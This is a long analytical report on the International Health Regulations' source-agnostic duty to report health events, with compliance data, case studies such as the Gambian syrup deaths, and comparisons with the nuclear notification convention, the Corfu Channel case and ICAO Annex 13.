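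An incident in Australia shows how this would work. On 1 June 2005, a week after the Assembly adopted the Regulations, the Indonesian embassy in Canberra closed after receiving a letter containing powder. The prime minister, John Howard, said the powder was some type of biological agent. A day later the federal police reported that it was not anthrax and very probably contained no dangerous bacteria. If the Regulations had already been in force, the powder would have counted as an event as long as it might cause disease, and Australia would have had to assess it. Australia would have had no reason to notify WHO, because the test result came within the 48 hours that Annex 1 allows for assessment and indicated that the powder was very probably not dangerous.

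If the powder had been anthrax, officials could have called the event unusual and its potential impact serious, which is enough for notification. Under the decision instrument, the sender's motive would have mattered only as one possible reason to call the event unusual.

### American forces abroad

The United States attached another understanding, about Article 9, under which states are to tell WHO of certain health risks outside their territory "as far as practicable". It does not consider a notification practicable if it would undermine its armed forces' ability to operate effectively in pursuit of national security interests. Iran objected to this too, saying that most states had strongly rejected such an exclusion when the United States proposed it at the talks, and that the exclusion was incompatible with the purpose of the Regulations, especially for forces operating abroad.

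Iran has a stronger case here. "Practicable" ordinarily means that something can be done, and a government can usually send WHO a message even when it would rather not reveal where its soldiers are. Whelan also lists the application of the Regulations to armed forces among the difficult issues in the talks, which fits Iran's account that the states had discussed an exclusion, and the final text contains no such exclusion. The United States would answer that "as far as practicable" is loose wording, which states chose because they wanted some discretion about risks abroad.

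The practical effect depends on where the soldiers are. If troops fall ill at a base in the United States, Article 6 applies, and it has no exception for cases where reporting is impracticable. If they fall ill at a base in another country, that country has the territorial duty to assess and report. But a territorial duty works poorly when a state cannot see what is happening on its territory. The host country's health ministry may have no access to the base hospital, and the United States, which does have access, has said that it may keep quiet.

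### Why ignore the cause?

The simplest argument for covering outbreaks of any origin is speed. It can take months to find out whether a germ came from an animal or a laboratory, but other countries need to know about the patients in the first few days. If the duty applied only to certain causes, a government could in good faith wait for the investigation before reporting, and the warning would arrive too late to be of much use.

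Ignoring cause also makes reporting less risky for governments. A government can notify WHO of nine unexplained cases without admitting that its laboratory was careless or its police missed a plot. It only has to answer the four questions in the decision instrument. But Article 6 asks for the source of the risk "where possible" in later updates, so a government that finds out it was at fault will eventually have to say so. If it foresees this on the first day, it may not report the cases.

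A third advantage is that the duties are harder to evade. If the Regulations covered only natural outbreaks, a government that wanted to hide one could claim to suspect sabotage and treat the matter as a state secret. If attacks carried heavier duties, as in the draft Article 45, a government could escape those duties by insisting that the outbreak was natural. When the duty is the same whatever the cause, the government gains nothing from either claim, and WHO can ask for case numbers without first arguing about the cause.

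Finally, Fidler points out that the weapons treaties were meant to control the making, transfer and use of weapons, but did not cover what should happen after someone used one. Somebody still has to find the patients, identify the agent and warn neighbouring countries. Health officials already do much of this work in natural outbreaks.

The argument for treating attacks differently is that an attacker may strike again. Officials may need to search for a second device and protect other likely targets abroad, whereas after a natural outbreak they look for the animal or water supply that caused it. A general duty to share health information does little to ensure that other governments are warned of further attacks. The draft article would not have required such warnings either, but its provision on samples would have helped foreign experts identify the agent. In the final text, states gave up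 that advantage in return for a duty that more of them could accept.

A rule that applies to events whatever their cause can still do little to prevent them. Phelan and Gostin criticise the 2005 Regulations for a "containment bias", a term they take from the legal scholar Ginevra Le Moli. The Regulations aimed to stop disease from crossing borders and did little to prevent outbreaks from starting, such as when a virus passes from animals to people. Amended Annex 1 now includes prevention among the core capacities. But preventing a laboratory leak takes different rules from preventing a spillover on a farm, so prevention can't be source-agnostic in the way that reporting can.

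### Would WHO be drawn into weapons politics?

Brazil, Iran and others feared that handling reports of attacks could harm WHO. WHO depends on governments to let its experts in and to tell it about embarrassing outbreaks. Governments might stop doing so if they came to see WHO as an arms inspector, and it would then lose access and information during ordinary outbreaks too, which are far more common than attacks.

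The fear became more concrete in December 2004, when a panel advising the UN Secretary-General recommended that WHO's Director-General keep the Security Council informed during any "suspicious or overwhelming" outbreak. The Council could send its own experts and order states to comply. Graham Pearson, a writer on biological arms control, warned that this was "treading on dangerous ground", because WHO's effectiveness depended on its political neutrality. Whelan saw the proposal as a problem for her talks, in which more than 190 countries were supposed to bind themselves voluntarily. She and her colleagues explained this to the officials preparing the Secretary-General's response.

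In his response in March 2005, Secretary-General Kofi Annan was more cautious about the Council's role but kept it. He said he was ready, in consultation with the Director-General, to bring to the Council's attention any overwhelming outbreak that threatened international peace and security. In June, China argued that there was no accepted standard for deciding when a contagious disease was such a threat, and that the Council should not repeat other agencies' work. Fidler thinks China's argument is legally weak, since the UN Charter leaves that decision to the Council alone.

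The final text of the Regulations reduces the danger to WHO by limiting its tasks. WHO receives health information, assesses the risk and offers help, but it never has to decide whether a state has broken an arms control treaty. This division of work seems sound on paper, and it is probably the main reason states could agree on a duty that covers attacks.

Source-agnostic duties cannot keep politics out altogether. If WHO experts visited a hospital and found an agent that does not occur in nature, their report would cause a diplomatic crisis even if it assigned no blame. The Regulations also cannot limit the Security Council's powers, because the UN Charter prevails over other agreements. But excluding attacks would not have solved this, because WHO would still have received reports of unexplained illness, and its experts might have learned only after arriving that an attack had caused some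 of them.

### The highest alert is for communicable disease only

The "pandemic emergency", which the 2024 amendments placed above the older public health emergency of international concern, departs from the principle of ignoring cause. The Director-General can declare one only if a communicable disease has caused the emergency. The event must also meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
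- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action across government and society.

A toxic ingredient in a widely exported medicine, or a radiological disaster that filled hospitals in a dozen countries, could meet all four criteria and still not qualify for the highest alert level. That level is therefore not source-agnostic, although the duty to report still is.

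The limit depends on the kind of agent, not on how it got out. A smallpox epidemic could become a pandemic emergency whether it began naturally, through a laboratory accident or with a deliberate release. A nerve agent release could not, because people do not catch nerve agent poisoning from one another the way they catch an infection. Anthrax is less clear because it is an infection but very rarely passes between people, and the Regulations do not define "communicable".

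Within the Regulations, the two levels differ little for most purposes. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations at either level, and WHO's new task of helping states get fair access to medicines and vaccines begins at the lower, older one. The higher level matters more under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty text that the Assembly adopted in 2025. The Agreement uses the same definition of a pandemic emergency and relies on the Director-General's declaration, so a chemical or radiological disaster cannot trigger the duties it reserves for pandemic emergencies.

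Limiting pandemic emergencies, the highest level of alert, to communicable diseases also brings back some of the delay that the 2005 text removed from reporting. A state can notify WHO of an illness that nobody understands, and the Director-General can declare the older kind of emergency on the same basis. Before declaring a pandemic emergency, the Director-General must know at least that the disease is communicable. If relatives and nurses fall ill after the first patients, doctors can often establish this before a laboratory identifies the agent. Establishing it is harder when many people in different places fall ill at once and may all have used the same product.

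## Do states report events on their territory, whatever the cause?

States report many events, but often late, and most of what they report is infectious disease. WHO logs the events it learns about, so it can tell who reported each one first and how long governments took to answer its questions. Every compliance figure leaves out the events that no one reported, because they can't be counted.

### Who tells WHO first

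A WHO report on acute public health events (2022) covers this log from 2001 to 2020. In that period WHO recorded 7,321 events worldwide and confirmed 5,013. Focal points and other national authorities were the first source for 34% of the confirmed events. WHO was listed as the first source for the rest, mostly because its staff had picked up a news story or a country office had passed on information. The Regulations only took effect in 2007, and from then until 2020 the states' annual share averaged 43%.

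That record overstates how far states fall short of their binding duty. A newspaper may run a story on the first evening, while the health ministry still has two days to assess the event. WHO then counts as the first source even if the ministry meets every deadline.

The figures for Africa are especially hard to interpret. States there were the first source for 28% of confirmed events, compared with 50 to 60% in the Americas and Europe. But WHO's country offices in Africa pass messages between the focal points and the regional office, so an event that a ministry reported to its WHO country office can appear in the log as one that WHO found itself. WHO also warns that a sharp fall in the African figure in 2015 may reflect a change in record-keeping.

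The clearest recent figures are for the Americas, from yearly reports by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which acts as WHO's regional office there (PAHO, 2020; PAHO, 2021; PAHO, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations*, 2024).

| Period | Events assessed | First reported by national authorities | Of these, through the focal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | 74 | 44 (59%) | 29 |
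| July 2020 to April 2021 | 60 | 40 (67%) | 21 |
| July 2023 to July 2024 | 169 | 133 (79%) | 104 |

States in the region are now the first to report about four in five events, and they more often use the channel that the Regulations prescribe. The focal points have also become easier to reach. In a June 2024 test, PAHO reached 33 of the 35 by both telephone and email, up from 29 a year earlier.

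The remaining fifth of events takes a lot of work to find. In the year to July 2024, PAHO's staff screened about 2.27 million articles and picked out 1,999 items worth following. They asked governments to verify 35 of these and got an answer for 31.

### Answering WHO's questions

Verification is the easiest duty to measure, because WHO knows when it sent the request and when the reply came. The 24-hour deadline for notification is much harder to check, because nobody outside a ministry knows exactly when it finished its assessment.

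In 2025 WHO sent states 255 verification requests, and they answered 61% within the 24 hours that Article 10 allows. These figures come from WHO's report to the 2026 Assembly, as summarised in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Third World Network briefing. Ramakrishnan complains that the report does not explain what happened to the other 100 or so requests. Some states may have replied on the second day and others never, a difference that matters during an outbreak.

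Older regional figures show some of the variation in response times. In the Americas in 2020, according to WHO, focal points answered 26 of 42 requests within a day, another eight within two days and four later than that. They did not answer the other four. European focal points answered 15 of 17 within a day. Both regions were dealing mostly with COVID-19, when ministries were unusually alert, so the 2020 figures probably overstate how quickly they usually respond. For the ten months to April 2021, PAHO reports a median wait of 1.5 days and a maximum of 28 days for the media reports that governments verified.

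States therefore missed the deadline for nearly two in five requests, even though a short acknowledgement is enough to meet it. This is the best evidence that states routinely break the Regulations, since it doesn't depend on judging whether an event was serious enough to report.

### How long outbreaks go unreported

Most of the delay in reporting an outbreak seems to occur before the government knows about it. Studies of timeliness usually divide the delay into the time from the start of the outbreak to its detection and the time from detection to notification.

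| Outbreaks studied | Median time to detection | Median time from detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| 22 fragile states, 2000–2010 | 29 days | Not measured |
| WHO African Region, 2017–2019 | 8 days | 3 days |
| Five countries, 2018–2022: viral haemorrhagic fevers | 6 days | Under 1 day |
| The same five countries: vaccine-preventable diseases | 16 days | Under 1 day |
| The same five countries: respiratory diseases | 4 days | Under 1 day |

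The first row comes from *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, a systematic review that found a usable detection date for only 16 outbreaks. Those detected through informal reports appeared to have gone unnoticed longest.

*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* is the source for the second row and also tracks changes over time. The median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, while the median time to notification rose from 1 day to 4. The two trends may be connected, because an outbreak caught in its first week is small and ambiguous, and officials may need longer to decide whether to report it. WHO probably still heard about outbreaks sooner in 2019 than in 2017, although medians cannot strictly be added.

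In Africa, the median reporting time for outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 was three days, the limit that the Regulations set at national level, but a quarter of outbreaks took nine days or more to report. Not all the slow governments broke the rules, because a district can hold a report for a week without the ministry missing a deadline.

The last three rows are from *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, which timed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify and seven more to complete the first steps of the response. "Notify" here means telling the country's own public health authorities, so the very short notification times in the table show that reporting within the country works, but are little evidence of how fast WHO is told.

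These countries met all three targets in 6 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, but in none of 10 outbreaks of measles, polio or yellow fever, one of which went undetected for 157 days. Clinicians presumably recognise a haemorrhagic fever as an emergency but see a few cases of measles as routine.

None of this research shows how fast states report a chemical leak. Only four of the 41 events were animal disease or chemical poisoning, and the other two studies cover outbreaks of infectious disease. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) attributes persistent problems with delays in Africa to weak health systems.

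### Would two governments report the same event?

Even a prompt and honest government has to decide whether an event passes the test in the decision instrument. In 2009 researchers tried to find out how consistently officials do this. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues published the results in 2011 in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, under the title *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*

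Of the 193 national focal points invited to apply the instrument to ten invented events, 74% took part. A panel of experts independently judged the same events and found five of them notifiable. For those five, between 76% and 91% of the focal points agreed with the panel, with a median of 82%. For the other five, agreement was between 42% and 60%, with a median of 51%, about what chance would give.

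Officials therefore tend to report too much. This is the better mistake for a warning system, because a missing report can leave other countries with less time to prepare, while an unnecessary one only takes up some WHO staff time. But for a typical notifiable event, nearly one focal point in five would, in good faith, not have reported it. The real share may be higher, because officials answering a questionnaire face no pressure from ministers worried about exports.

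Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, examined how the instrument handles new and re-emerging infections. They concluded that more prescriptive criteria, and training for the people who report, could improve the results. But the four questions are loose because they have to cover a poisoned river as well as a virus. Precise thresholds would probably have to differ by type of danger, so officials would need to know what they were dealing with before they could apply them.

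In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents said they had never notified WHO of a potential emergency. When deciding whether to notify, 76% said they relied mostly or completely on the decision instrument, and 4% said they did not use it. Only 5% said they had ever decided against notifying a potential emergency. Some of their reasons were legitimate, such as a local outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad, but one respondent had applied the instrument late and another wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Because a survey is a weak way to detect concealment, the 5% is best taken as a minimum.

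WHO staff who handle the messages are more positive. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, conclude from a decade of experience in the Western Pacific that the system has worked there. They credit regular exercises and the trust that officials build up between emergencies. They were assessing their own office's work, but their point about exercises fits the European figures, which rose after WHO ran workshops and simulations for focal points there.

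### Chemicals, radiation and bad products

Of the 5,013 events that WHO confirmed between 2001 and 2020, 80% were infectious diseases and another 5% were animal diseases that threatened people. Natural disasters and unsafe food made up about 5% each. WHO counted 76 events involving medicines and other medical products and 73 involving chemicals. Radiation events were rare enough to be grouped with several other causes in a residual category.

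Chemical events should make up a low share, because poisons do not multiply and most spills stay local. Still, 73 chemical events in twenty years is fewer than four a year for the whole world. Under the decision instrument, even a poisoning with no risk to other countries can be notifiable, so there should be many more. Either states are concealing these events or officials do not think of them as health events at all, and the second explanation seems at least as likely. Focal points have complained that WHO's guidance treats chemical and radiation events as peripheral.

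Some governments do use the Regulations this way. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, WHO posted 24 U.S. events on its secure website in that period. Half concerned influenza, but others included an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. PAHO reports that 12 of the 90 events confirmed in the Americas in the year to July 2024 were not infectious. Six involved products, five were disasters and one was chemical.

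Four well-known cases show how the news travels when the danger is not an infection.

**Fukushima, 2011.** On 11 March, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan informed the IAEA the same day, and the IAEA shared information with WHO and other organisations under a joint plan for radiation emergencies. The Regulations provide for WHO to alert the IAEA, but in this case information mainly went from the IAEA to WHO, because a nuclear plant's operators and regulators learn of a failure long before doctors see any patients.

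**Melamine in Chinese milk, 2008.** Suppliers added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so it would pass protein tests. The milk made about 300,000 infants ill and killed six. The dairy company Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang on 2 August, but the city did not tell the province until 9 September, 38 days later. Annex 1 requires reporting "immediately" at this stage but sets no limit in hours. Fonterra, Sanlu's part-owner in New Zealand, also knew in early August, and the New Zealand government raised the matter with Beijing in September. Sanlu announced a recall on 11 September, and WHO then warned other countries through INFOSAN, an international network of food safety authorities.

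On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The British government publicly identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent on 12 March. It asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons for help, which confirmed the identification on 12 April. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Britain also notified WHO in the first days, because WHO shares most notifications only with other governments.

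**Contaminated medicines.** Doctors in the Gambia noticed in July 2022 that young children were dying of kidney failure. The Gambia reported four syrups to WHO in September, and on 5 October WHO warned the world that they contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, two toxic solvents. Similar syrups killed children in Indonesia and Uzbekistan. Uzbekistan reported the syrups found there to WHO on 22 December, and WHO issued an alert in January 2023. On 30 September 2025, WHO learned of clusters of sick children in India, and on 8 October the Indian drug regulator confirmed that it had found one of these solvents in at least three medicines.

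In each case, a specialised channel carried much of the information: nuclear regulators, food authorities, the chemical weapons body or drug regulators. States have a legal duty to report events whatever the cause, but how the information travels often depends on the cause. This works tolerably well when the cause is obvious from the start, as it was at Fukushima. In The Gambia, however, children were dying for weeks before doctors had an explanation, and no specialist body handles unexplained deaths. A duty to report whatever the cause is most useful in that situation.

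The syrups also show why it helps to give the duty to report to the state with the patients. An Indian company made the syrups that reached the Gambia, and India's regulator later said its own samples were free of the solvents. If only the country of manufacture had had a duty to report, other countries might have waited a long time for a warning.

### No declared emergency has been a poisoning or a radiation leak

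The emergencies of international concern declared to date have all involved infectious diseases. Hamblion counts seven up to 2022: influenza in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, Ebola again in 2019, COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022. The Director-General declared a second mpox emergency in August 2024, which was still in force the following June (WHO, 2025). In 2026 an Emergency Committee met on an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and WHO (2026) announced updated recommendations in November. This is presumably the ninth emergency, because the Director-General issues temporary recommendations only once an emergency exists.

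WHO did not declare an international emergency over Fukushima or the syrups, although by January 2023 it had linked the syrups to more than 300 deaths in three countries. It dealt with the syrups through product alerts and an appeal to regulators and manufacturers. A declaration might have added little, since the remedy was to take bottles off shelves. But in nearly twenty years WHO has used this power only for infections, even though on paper it covers every cause, and health ministries may reasonably conclude that the rest of the Regulations are mainly about infections too.

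### States are least prepared for the unusual causes

Each year states score themselves from 0 to 100% on 15 core capacities. For 2023, 194 of 196 states did so, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). For 2025, 191 of 197 did, but Ramakrishnan notes that WHO's latest report gives no trends for the individual capacities.

In 2023, surveillance, the capacity that matters most for noticing outbreaks, had the highest average score in the Americas at 79%, down from 85% the year before. Caribbean states gave themselves an average of 36% for chemical events and 37% for radiation emergencies. The only other capacities that averaged below 60% in the Caribbean were legal instruments (51%) and infection prevention and control (53%), so surveillance there must have averaged at least 60%, well above the scores for chemicals and radiation.

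The gap varies by region. In North America the lowest average for any capacity was 70%, so chemical and radiation events must have averaged at least that. Wealth and industry each explain some of the variation. Under a source-based rule, a small island with no reactor and few factories would have little reason to train radiation specialists. A territorial duty gives it a reason, because it must assess the event itself if contaminated goods arrive by ship.

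Self-assessments can be unreliable because a ministry can overrate itself, or score itself low to attract aid. The ranking of capacities within one region is more believable than the scores themselves, since a government has no particular motive to underrate its chemical capacity while rating its surveillance highly.

### What happens to a state that stays silent

A state that fails to report an event faces few consequences. The Regulations contain no fines or other sanctions, even though a government may avoid other countries' restrictions, and the loss of trade and tourism they can cause, by not reporting.

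A state that thinks another has broken the rules can use Article 56. The two must first try to settle the dispute through negotiation, mediation or any other peaceful means. If that fails, they can agree to refer it to the Director-General. Arbitration is possible only between states that have accepted it, either for all disputes or for the particular one. A dispute between WHO and a state goes to the Health Assembly. States have made little use of these procedures, understandably, because a government harmed by a neighbour's failure to report would have to show that an earlier warning would have helped, and it could expect the neighbour to examine its own reporting in return.

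WHO could embarrass states that delay by naming them, but in its regular reporting it mostly doesn't. Its 2024 report to the Assembly has one sentence on the problem, which mentions continued delays in notification and verification during 2023 but gives no numbers and names no country. This is probably deliberate, because WHO depends on the same governments for future reports.

The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) created a committee of all the parties under a new Article 54 bis. Some states had proposed a committee on compliance during the negotiations, but this committee is "facilitative and consultative in nature only", and the article calls for it to be non-punitive. It can discuss why states find the duties hard to meet and help them find money and expertise, but it cannot rule that a particular government broke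 Article 6.

WHO's invitation scheduled the committee's first meeting for two and a half hours a day over three days from 31 August 2026. In that time the parties had to deal with the terms of reference for the committee and a subcommittee. They also had to agree by consensus on terms for the new funding mechanism, according to a paper by the Council of the EU. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, who criticised the drafts, worried more about control over WHO and the money than about governments that fail to report.

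There is a case for a committee that cannot impose penalties. A penalty will not help a district without a laboratory detect an outbreak sooner, and the studies of timeliness suggest that late detection causes more of the delay than reluctance to report. Penalties could also make concealment more attractive to a government that has already missed a deadline. But a committee without penalties does nothing about a government that knows of an outbreak and chooses not to report it.

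The main safeguard against that kind of silence is the chance of being found out, which depends on WHO having enough people to look. According to Ramakrishnan, the committee that oversees WHO's emergency work reported in 2026 that the agency's emergency workforce had shrunk by 23%.

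## How do other treaties decide which state must act?

The Regulations put the duty to report on the state where an event happens, because its doctors see the patients and its officials can reach the hospital. Rules on other cross-border dangers often require action from the state where the danger starts, because that state knows the facility and may be able to prevent the harm.

Four rules cover the main options. The 1986 *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires notice from the state whose reactor or other nuclear activity is involved in the accident. The *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, place the duty on the state of origin. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing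 to warn ships of mines in its waters, without finding that Albania had laid them. *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), which is Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, gives the investigation to the state where the accident occurred and gives several other states a part in it.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Which state must act | Do cause and fault matter? | What the state must do |
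|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health Regulations** | An event that may become an international health emergency | The state where the event happens | No | Assess the event, notify WHO and keep it informed |
| **Nuclear convention** | A nuclear accident that may spread radioactive material to another state at levels that matter for safety | The state that has jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity | The source must be a listed nuclear activity, but fault does not matter | Notify the IAEA and the states at risk at once, then send details |
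| **Prevention articles** | A lawful activity that risks significant physical harm abroad | The state of origin | The activity must create the risk, and the state is at fault only if it takes too little care | Assess the risk, license the activity and take all appropriate measures against harm |
| **Corfu Channel** | A danger to other states' ships that the coastal state knows about | The state whose waters contain the danger | It does not matter who created the danger, but the state must have known of it | Notify shipping and warn ships that are approaching |
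| **Annex 13** | An aircraft accident or serious incident | The state of occurrence, with help from the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture | No | Notify the other states, protect the evidence, investigate and publish a report |

These rules differ in legal force. The nuclear convention binds its parties. A state may depart from most of Annex 13 if it tells ICAO, but its duty to hold an inquiry into a fatal accident involving a foreign aircraft comes from the Chicago Convention itself. The prevention articles are only a draft. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. But much of their content restates a duty of prevention that the International Court of Justice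 has recognised as existing law. The Corfu Channel judgment bound only Britain and Albania, but governments still cite it as a statement of general law.

### Nuclear accidents: the state that runs the reactor

A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the government told no one abroad. On 28 April instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now lists 136 parties to it, including WHO.

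The convention puts no duty on states that detect radiation, even though Sweden had noticed the danger before the Soviet Union admitted to it. Swedish instruments could measure the radiation that had already arrived, but only Soviet officials could find out what had happened inside the reactor and how much more might escape. The convention calls for this kind of information: the facility involved, the quantity, composition and height of the release, its predicted behaviour, and the protective measures taken outside the plant.

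The convention places the duty on the state that controls the activity, wherever it takes place. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", as well as the transport of nuclear fuel and the use of radioactive materials to power spacecraft. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. If the convention had existed then, the Soviet Union would have had to warn Canada. Under the present Regulations, Canada would have had to assess the debris on its own territory and notify WHO if the debris met the test for notification.

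The state must notify "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The state must report what it knows of the "assumed or established cause", but need not wait for an explanation before sending the first message. The duty is the same whether an earthquake or a careless operator caused the leak. The convention is less clear about sabotage, because it applies to an "accident" and does not specify whether that includes a deliberate release.

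A source-based duty is hard to enforce when no state admits to being the source. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its facilities had released it. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the convention may not have required a warning. Even if the levels had been dangerous, other governments would first have had to prove where the ruthenium came from.

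A state without nuclear facilities may border one that has them but has not joined the convention. If the first state asks, the IAEA must study whether a radiation monitoring system is feasible there. Such a system would give that state some chance of detecting a release that its neighbour has no treaty duty to announce.

The convention has stronger dispute procedures than the Regulations. If two parties cannot settle a dispute within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one has opted out of those procedures. A judgment years later would have helped Sweden less than the information would have in 1986, but the possibility of a case gives a government some reason not to hide an accident.

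### Prevention: the state that can stop the activity

A state of origin can do more than warn others after an accident. It can inspect a plant, order repairs or refuse it a licence, none of which the affected state can do across the border. The Commission's articles therefore require the state of origin to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk.

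A state is the state of origin if someone plans or carries out the activity on its territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Territory normally determines which state must act. The main exception is a foreign ship passing through coastal waters, for which the state whose flag it flies must act. The duty is therefore territorial in the everyday sense, but it depends on where the activity happens, whereas the duty under the Regulations depends on where the illness or other danger appears.

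The articles apply to any lawful activity that creates a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission decided against listing the activities because a list would be incomplete and technology would soon make it obsolete. The drafters of the Regulations gave up their list of diseases for much the same reason. The Commission limited the articles to harm from an activity's physical consequences, such as a chemical spill, mainly to exclude disputes over monetary and economic policy. The articles therefore do not cover a change in interest rates, even if it ruins a neighbour's economy.

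Before such an activity begins, the state must have the risk assessed and decide whether to authorise the activity. It must also review activities already under way. If an operator breaks the terms of its licence, the state must respond, if necessary by withdrawing the licence. The affected state also takes part, since it may know best which of its ecosystems are vulnerable. Both states must cooperate in good faith, but the affected state cannot veto the activity.

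The standard is due diligence, the care reasonably expected of a good government. A state can meet it even if an accident on its territory poisons a neighbour's river. As an example of a state falling short, the Commission cites the 1986 pollution of the Rhine by the Swiss company Sandoz, after which Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately. More dangerous activities require more care. The Commission also expects more from rich states than from poor ones, though it expects even a poor state to keep some watch over hazardous activities.

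During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. In the arbitration that followed, Britain and the United States disagreed about whose standards applied. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted care in proportion to what was at stake. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking the duty to amend laws that were too weak. A government therefore cannot defend itself by saying it applied its usual rules.

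Under due diligence, the state of origin must look for risky activities on its territory, but it is not responsible for consequences that no well-informed observer could have foreseen. Under the Regulations, by contrast, notification is more likely when an event is unexplained. The difference makes sense because a government can count patients with an illness nobody understands, even though it cannot license or inspect a hazard nobody has imagined.

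### Corfu Channel: the state that knew of the danger

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Forty-four men died. Britain suspected that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the International Court of Justice found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge and concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

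Albania lost anyway, because the Court found that it must have known about the mines. The Court said that control of the waters was not enough to prove this, because a state does not necessarily know, and is not automatically presumed to know, of every unlawful act on its territory. But a foreign victim can rarely collect direct evidence there, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

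There was a good deal of evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying. It had watched the channel closely for months and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The nearest mine lay only 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Experts appointed by the Court sent a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and the observers could both see and hear it. The journal note *Corfu Channel Case* records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented. He objected that one cannot condemn a state on the basis of probabilities.

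Once Albania knew of the minefield, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the British ships as they approached. The Court accepted that a general notice might have been impossible if the mines had been laid the night before. Albania could still have warned the ships directly, because an Albanian lookout reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. The Court derived these duties from basic humanity, from the freedom of ships to use the sea, and from the principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

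This comes closer to the Regulations than either source-based rule. The state with the danger on its territory had to disclose it, even though someone else might have created it. The Court also said that such a state may have to explain what happened, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing about the act or who committed it. WHO's power to ask for verification rests on a similar idea, but adds a 24-hour limit that the general law lacks.

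The Corfu Channel duty depends on knowledge, so a government that does not watch its coast may escape it. The Regulations are meant to close this gap by requiring surveillance, so a government that is ignorant because it kept no watch has already failed to meet an obligation.

The judgment also helps explain why so much of the burden falls on the territorial state. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. If other states may not enter to look for mines, only the territorial state can give the warning.

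### Air accidents: several states with different tasks

An aircraft may be designed in one country, assembled in a second, and flown by an airline based in a third, then crash in a fourth. Annex 13 gives each of these states a role.

The state of occurrence must notify the others with minimal delay, even if details are missing. It protects the wreckage and other evidence, runs the investigation and aims to publish a final report within twelve months. The annex gives it this role because the crash site is on its territory, where its police can close a road and its investigators can question witnesses.

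The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture must send the investigating state any relevant information they have about the aircraft and crew. Each may appoint a representative, who can visit the site, examine the wreckage and see all the relevant evidence. If the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms, each must appoint one when the investigating state asks. The operator's state has this separate role only if it has taken over some or all of the registry state's functions for an aircraft on lease, charter or interchange from another state's register.

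States whose citizens have died or suffered serious injuries have fewer rights in the investigation. They may send an expert to the site and receive progress updates and the final report. They have an interest in the accident but may know nothing about the aircraft.

The annex also covers cases where the state of occurrence fails to act. The state of registry can then ask it to hand over the investigation, or, if the state of registry does not ask, the states of the operator, design and manufacture can do so, in that order. If 30 days pass without a reply, the state that asked should investigate with whatever information it has, but it does not gain a right to enter the crash site. Over the high seas, where there is no territorial state, the state of registry leads the investigation and the nearest states help.

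If the state where a serious incident occurred does not know of it, the state of registry or of the operator must notify that state. This can happen after a near-collision, which may leave no wreckage to find. The Regulations have a weaker equivalent in the duty to inform WHO of certain risks abroad.

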